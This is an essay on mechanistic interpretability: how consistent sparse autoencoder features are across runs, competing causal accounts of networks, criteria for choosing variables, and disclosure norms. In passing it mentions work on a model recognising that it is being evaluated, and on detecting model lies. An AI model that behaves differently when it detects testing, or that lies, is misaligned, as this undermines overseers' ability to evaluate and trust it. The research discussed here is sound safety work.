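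Features in GPT-2 seem to combine in this way. The researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 features in a dictionary. This autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Its 2,304 parts accounted for 55% of the variation in the directions, so many features are at least partly combinations of others. The other 45% might be new information, or combinations that the second autoencoder missed.

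### Do different training runs find the same features?

Even with the dictionary size fixed, the features depend on the random seed used for training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of the same feature in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, and autoencoders with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear interpretations, so a feature can be interpretable even if other runs don't reproduce it.

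This could happen because training stops at imperfect solutions, in which case better training would help, or because several equally good solutions exist. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the many local optima of the training objective, an explanation consistent with both possibilities.

More data helps to a limited extent. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). The share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features have settled. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that training on a fixed fraction of the data eventually gives the same features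 as training on all of it. But the proof assumes that all the best solutions share the same features, and the differences between runs give reason to doubt that.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the most detailed account so far of what varies. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and the test looked only at decoder directions. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never, and how many did so depended on the type of autoencoder:

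| Type | Average features active | Variance explained | In at least 95% of other runs | In at most 5% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Choosing the most stable type means explaining the least variance. Longer training didn't remove the unstable features. In the main TopK experiment, their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

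The unstable features matter less to GPT-2's predictions than the stable ones, but they aren't random noise, because the space they span is largely the same across runs even though the individual directions change. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data that had 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 20 features confined to a plane and the other 80 unrestricted. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs found roughly the same plane but used different directions within it. This resembles block identifiability, and it suggests that at least some of the instability in GPT-2 comes from a choice of variables that the training objective doesn't determine.

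We can't safely treat the unstable features as one block and intervene on it as a whole. They span at least 59% of the layer's dimensions and the stable features span at least 80%, so the two spaces must overlap. Different runs may therefore divide the same information differently between stable and unstable features, and Zaghw and colleagues' theorem doesn't allow that kind of mixing.

### Can we make the features more stable?

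Gerasimov and colleagues had some success combining runs. They pooled the features from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with those that reappeared most often. After brief training, its features were more stable than those of an ordinary autoencoder, and it explained nearly as much variance.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty for large weights in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. In Pythia-70M, this raised the share of active features that closely matched across three runs from under 2% to about 35%. Most of this increase comes from having fewer features. With *k* set to 40, the penalty left only 1,699 of the 16,384 features active, so the number of shared features rose from fewer than 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 features would do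 much the same, but they didn't test one.

Researchers may be able to tell which features are stable from a single run. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used six statistics from one run on Pythia-70M to score features for stability. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method scored the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to those of its neighbours. Features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

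Their results also show that stability depends heavily on *k*. The share of features that appeared in all three runs was 64% with *k* at 64, 56% at 128 and only 3% at 256. Most features were inactive at the highest setting, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable. A researcher who wants reproducible features would choose a low *k*, but reproducibility doesn't make them the right units. In the example of colours and shapes, every run with six features might find "blue" and "square", while every run with nine might find "blue square".

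## Do the competing accounts conflict, and is one choice of variables right?

Two explanations of the same network can differ without conflicting. Méloux and colleagues call explanations incompatible if they share a goal and a way of simplifying the network but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. Explanations of different behaviours, or at different levels of detail, don't count as incompatible. Pluralists in the philosophy of science point out that such explanations often coexist, and Méloux and colleagues held the goal and the kind of simplification fixed to exclude these cases.

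If the remaining explanations all pass every intervention, there is a good argument that they can all be true, even though calling them "incompatible" suggests that at most one is.

### Can two correct accounts of one network contradict each other?

The weights determine a complete neuron-level model of the network. A high-level account adds an algorithm and a translation of states and edits between it and the network. The account is correct if the two always give matching results under this translation, and whether they do can be calculated from the neuron-level model. Correct accounts therefore can't contradict one another, because they all follow from the same consistent model.

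This is easy to accept when one account is a more detailed version of another, as when M adds B₁ and B₂ to an account in which the four objects determine the answer directly.

Two accounts are harder to reconcile when neither is a more detailed version of the other. For example, M groups the four units in the hand-built network's first hidden layer by pair, while the rival account groups them by falls and rises. These accounts are incompatible by Méloux and colleagues' definition. But they conflict no more than sorting a pack of cards by suit conflicts with sorting it by rank, because both summarise the same four numbers, and anyone who knows those numbers can work out both accounts.

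The same is true of And-Or and And-Or-And. Each algorithm fits the network under some permitted map, so both accounts hold. They would conflict only if someone left out the map and said that the network runs And-Or and nothing else, and the interventions don't rule out other algorithms.

Some philosophers would prefer causal claims that don't depend on a list of variables. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) describes how Woodward first defined causes relative to a set of variables, then dropped this condition from his most general notion of cause. Roughly, under the later definition, X causes Y if it does so relative to at least one suitable set. In the network with y = h₁ + h₂, this definition makes h₂ a cause of y, even though h₂ has no effect while we hold the sum fixed. But it also makes the contrived variable that linked gender to verbs a cause of the verb. It avoids contradictions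 by admitting all these variables, so it gives no basis for preferring one over another. The paper defends the older, relative definition because it keeps causal claims tied to what we can manipulate.

Even when all the accounts are true, the choice of variables matters because it can affect what people do. Suppose two engineers are each told to change the gender of a sentence's subject and nothing else. One uses the gender and number directions, g and n, and changes g while holding n fixed, which leaves the verb alone. The other has mistaken the rotated variable d for gender and changes d while holding its partner e fixed, which can turn "is" into "are". They would agree about the result of either edit, but not about which edit the instruction calls for.

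### When are two interpretations the same?

Some accounts that seem to conflict may be the same account in different words. Under the test Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

Whether M and M* differ depends on what counts as implementing an interpretation. Suppose a device has exactly the parts that M* describes, so the part recording whether the first pair matches affects nothing downstream. If each variable has to be a separate part, this device implements M* but not M, because no part does the job of B₁. The two interpretations then differ. But if we allow any one-to-one change of variables within a layer, we can translate an implementation of M that has both variables in one layer into an implementation of M*, and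 vice versa. For such networks, the two interpretations are then equivalent.

Sun and Toneva avoid this problem by defining interpretations relative to a chosen level of abstraction. They show that a definition that doesn't specify a level has pathological results. Their criterion is useful for comparing interpretations once we have chosen what can count as a variable, but we can't use it to make that choice.

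They also developed a way to compare two networks without writing down either algorithm. It creates variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour, so each variant should keep its original's interpretation. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are closer when a linear map can turn one into the other more accurately. If the networks share an interpretation, a network should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If it is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

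The test used six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10: four that sort the numbers and two that count them. Each algorithm was implemented by 100 transformers. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, scores averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

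These results are encouraging on the question of whether a small model can stand in for a large one. But they don't help us choose between the pair g and n and the rotated pair d and e, because both pairs describe the same activations in the same network.

### Does each account answer its own question?

Pluralists think we don't need to settle on one account. If both are correct, we should use whichever answers our question. Dong recommends asking whether to use X as a cause in a particular type of study, instead of asking "Is X a cause?" A psychologist comparing the hand-built network with an infant wants to know about matching, so B₁ and B₂ are good variables. An engineer who wants to know how the network reacts when objects change from 1 to 0 may do better with falls and rises.

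Different tasks also require different amounts of identification, so a single standard would be too strict for some or too weak for others. Joshi and colleagues suggest that if we only want to separate two classes of input, it is enough to know the variables up to a reversible linear change, because such a change doesn't affect whether a straight boundary can separate the classes. Steering a model may require only the right group of variables, while editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual variables.

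Pluralism is less convincing when the competing accounts answer the same question. The 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues found for one XOR network all came from asking where the network runs a given algorithm. A pluralist could reply that this question was too vague and that each mapping answers a more precise version of it. But then every contrived mapping also answers its own question about what the network computes according to that mapping, so pluralists need some way to decide which questions are worth asking.

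Another option is to keep only what the competing accounts have in common. Joshi and colleagues describe a proposal by Barbiero and colleagues (2026), who specify a set of transformations that should leave an explanation unchanged. If one of these transformations does change the explanation, the change comes from the interpreter's choice of description. For example, in the plane of g and n, a straight line separates the states that produce "is" from those that produce "are". The line stays straight if we rotate the variables, but a non-linear change of variables can bend it. If we allow every one-to-one change, little remains except a list of edits and their results. We would have to decide which transformations to allow, which is much the same problem as choosing the variables.

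### Are some variables better than others?

I call people realists if they hold that some variables are better than others for reasons that don't depend on a researcher's taste. Woodward gives a means-ends argument for this view. If the goal is causal explanation, whether a variable serves that goal depends on the system we are studying. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice 2024) lists seven criteria that Woodward proposes for choosing variables.

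We can try them on the pair g and n and on the rotated pair d and e. We keep the earlier values and also assume that n is 0.5 for plural subjects, that g determines whether a later singular sentence uses "he" or "she", and that all four combinations of gender and number are equally common.

| Woodward's criterion | g and n | d and e |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Variables are well-defined targets for interventions | Yes | Yes |
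| 2. Their effects are unambiguous | Setting n fixes the verb, whichever other variable we hold fixed | Setting d to 0.35 can give "is" or "are", depending on e |
| 3. We can change each one independently of the others | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Causally unconnected variables are statistically independent | Yes | No, their correlation is −0.6 |
| 5. Causal relationships are as close to deterministic as possible | n alone determines the verb | The verb depends on both variables |
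| 6. Relationships are stable when background conditions change | The effect of n is the same for every g | The effect of d depends on e |
| 7. The graph accurately represents causal dependencies | Yes, with one arrow to the verb and one to the pronoun | Yes, with two arrows to each |

(The fourth criterion is a simplified version of the causal Markov condition, which also covers variables that become independent once we know their causes.)

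Both pairs easily meet the first and third criteria, because researchers with full access to the network can set either pair to any values they like. The seventh doesn't distinguish the pairs either, since each graph is accurate for its own variables. The other four criteria favour g and n.

This is a good case for realism. Woodward didn't design these criteria for neural networks, yet several of them favor the same variables, which are also the directions that later parts of the network use. The choice of variables still depends on our interests, because we chose the verb and the pronoun as the effects to explain. Given those effects, though, the network and the data determined how well each pair met the criteria.

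Individual neurons may also match meaningful variables more closely than researchers used to think. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* discusses work by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who argues that a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive and negative sides of a neuron) had one main function. Zvi considers this work important but thinks some reactions overstated it, and warns against treating the 90% figure as a direct improvement on an earlier figure of 1.7%.

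If the result holds up, it strengthens the case for using neurons as variables, but it wouldn't settle how to group them. The unit u₁ has one clear function, detecting a fall in the first pair, and still belongs to two different groupings.

### Why the criteria can favour an empty explanation

The same criteria of determinism and stability favour M* over M for the final step, which is a stranger result. In M*, D₂ alone determines the answer, and its effect never depends on D₁. In M, the effect of B₁ reverses when B₂ changes, because a match in the first pair makes the answer yes if the second pair also matches and no if it doesn't.

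Most people would still say that M is the better explanation. D₂ makes the final step simpler only because it already equals the answer. M has the simpler early step, since B₁ depends on two inputs and D₂ depends on all four. But the criteria include no rule for weighing a simpler early step against a simpler final one.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, makes a general version of this objection. Woodward's interventionist theory defines causes by what would happen if we manipulated them, and it counts anything that can take at least two values as a variable. Franklin-Hall argues that this is too permissive for the theory to explain why some high-level explanations are better than detailed ones.

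One of Franklin-Hall's examples is a car that crashes on a bend at 50 miles per hour. Suppose it would have crashed at any speed above 30. The fact that the car was going faster than 30 seems to explain the crash better than its exact speed does. Interventionists usually account for this by appealing to proportionality, the requirement that a cause include just enough for its effect. But a variable whose only values are 50 and 20 miles per hour seems proportional too, since one value leads to a crash and the other doesn't.

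We could also require the variable's values to cover every possibility. Franklin-Hall argues that this goes too far the other way and favours explanations that are almost empty. One value could include every circumstance that would cause a crash, from speeding to a burst tyre, and the other could include everything else. The explanation would then be that the car crashed because something happened that makes it crash. Franklin-Hall considers balancing this requirement against stability, but concludes that even the combination doesn't favour the explanations scientists actually give. D₂ has a similar problem, since it specifies only that the layer is in a state that leads to yes.

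Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that interventionism can explain why we prefer moderately abstract explanations, because they balance specificity and generality. That balance may be enough to reject D₂, which leaves out how the network gets from the objects to the answer. It may not be enough to choose between grouping units by pair and grouping them by falls and rises, as both seem moderately abstract.

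Franklin-Hall's *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation* (2019) proposes looking for the causes that make an event most stable while requiring the least detail. D₂ seems to provide stability with little detail, so we would probably still need another rule to exclude it. We also can't simply appeal to the idea of a mechanism. Franklin-Hall's *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016) argues that philosophers of mechanism have yet to supply adequate standards for causes, parts and levels of explanation. We would need a standard for parts to decide whether a direction in activation space counts as one.

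Rice argues that Woodward's criteria apply only when the goal is causal explanation, whereas all scientists have to build models from the data and techniques they have. A successful variable may therefore be only the best of those available. White-box access removes the limits on measurement, but researchers can still find only the variables their methods can detect. If linear directions do well partly because linear methods are easy to use, their success is weaker evidence that networks are naturally divided that way.

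### Are prediction and control enough?

Pragmatists would rather judge an interpretation by what it lets us do. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, Nanda and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing measurable proxy tasks on which success would help with an ultimate goal, and judging progress by results on those tasks rather than by internal measures such as how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's move to such tasks, gives as one influential example Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it) in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

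Past work gives this view some support. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams produced different maps of the same model, and that such maps generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks like lie detection. If we want to catch lies, a detector's accuracy on new lies matters more than whether its variables are unique.

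Pragmatists also have a good answer to underdetermination by variable choice. M and M* give the same result for every edit once we translate between them. Someone who wants only to predict and control the network can therefore use whichever is easier to work with.

Researchers want a method to work outside the tests they used to develop it. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on these proxy tests supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations of the model's internals under which the method would pass the tests but fail at the real task. They cite model edits that stopped working when researchers paraphrased the prompt, and classifiers built on autoencoder features that failed on a different kind of data.

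For example, suppose a team treats d as if it represented number and copies it from "the women" into a run on "the man", holding e fixed. This raises n from −0.5 to 1, and the verb correctly changes to "are". If every test uses a feminine plural as the source and a masculine singular as the base, d gets a perfect score. But copying d from "the men" into the same run raises n only to 0, so the verb stays "is". Copying n instead changes the verb to "are" in both cases.

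A pragmatist can sensibly fix this by adding masculine plurals to the tests, but only if someone suspects that gender matters. Asking which other variables could explain a good score can reveal similar gaps in the tests before a method fails in use.

### What should researchers disclose?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that interpretability researchers adopt a norm from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally explain what allows them to identify it. They argue that interpretability researchers often report a good score on some test as if it established a unique mechanism, when such validation does not rule out other mechanisms.

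Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Five papers treated a score as support for a causal claim without separating it from those assumptions, and three did so partially. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so we can't tell from these figures how common the problem is.

A larger audit of 30 papers provides limited evidence. Two coders judged the papers from their abstracts and basic details, and again found no dedicated section on assumptions, but an abstract can't show whether the full paper has one. The coders also often disagreed about how much the papers disclosed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26. Lin and Liu counted between 19 and 26 papers that used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

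The recommendation doesn't depend much on these numbers. Lin and Liu ask researchers to:

- say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim;
- name the strategy that identifies the cause;
- list the assumptions it needs, with reasons and evidence;
- for each core assumption, test it, show how the results change without it, or say what would count against it;
- explain what happens to the conclusion if an assumption fails.

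A claim about a circuit might assume that patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway. Stating this assumption lets other researchers test it, which may settle the disagreement. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections stating such assumptions could become a formality, and they ask reviewers to distinguish real tests from boilerplate.

Disclosing the choice of variables works differently, because no intervention can show that B₁ and B₂ are right and D₁ and D₂ are wrong. Disclosure can still resolve disagreements that arise because papers don't state their variables. Suppose one paper reports that a network runs And-Or and another reports that it runs And-Or-And. With full disclosure, both could report that And-Or-And fits better under rotations and that the two algorithms fit about equally well under non-linear maps. The papers would then agree about the experiments, and readers could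 see that any remaining disagreement was about whether non-linear maps are acceptable.

Researchers can also repeat the analysis with other reasonable sets of variables and report which conclusions change. If every set they try leads to the same edit for changing whether a model refuses a dangerous request, a safety team can use that result without deciding which set is best. If different sets lead to different edits, the team should test those edits on the requests it cares about before relying on any of them.
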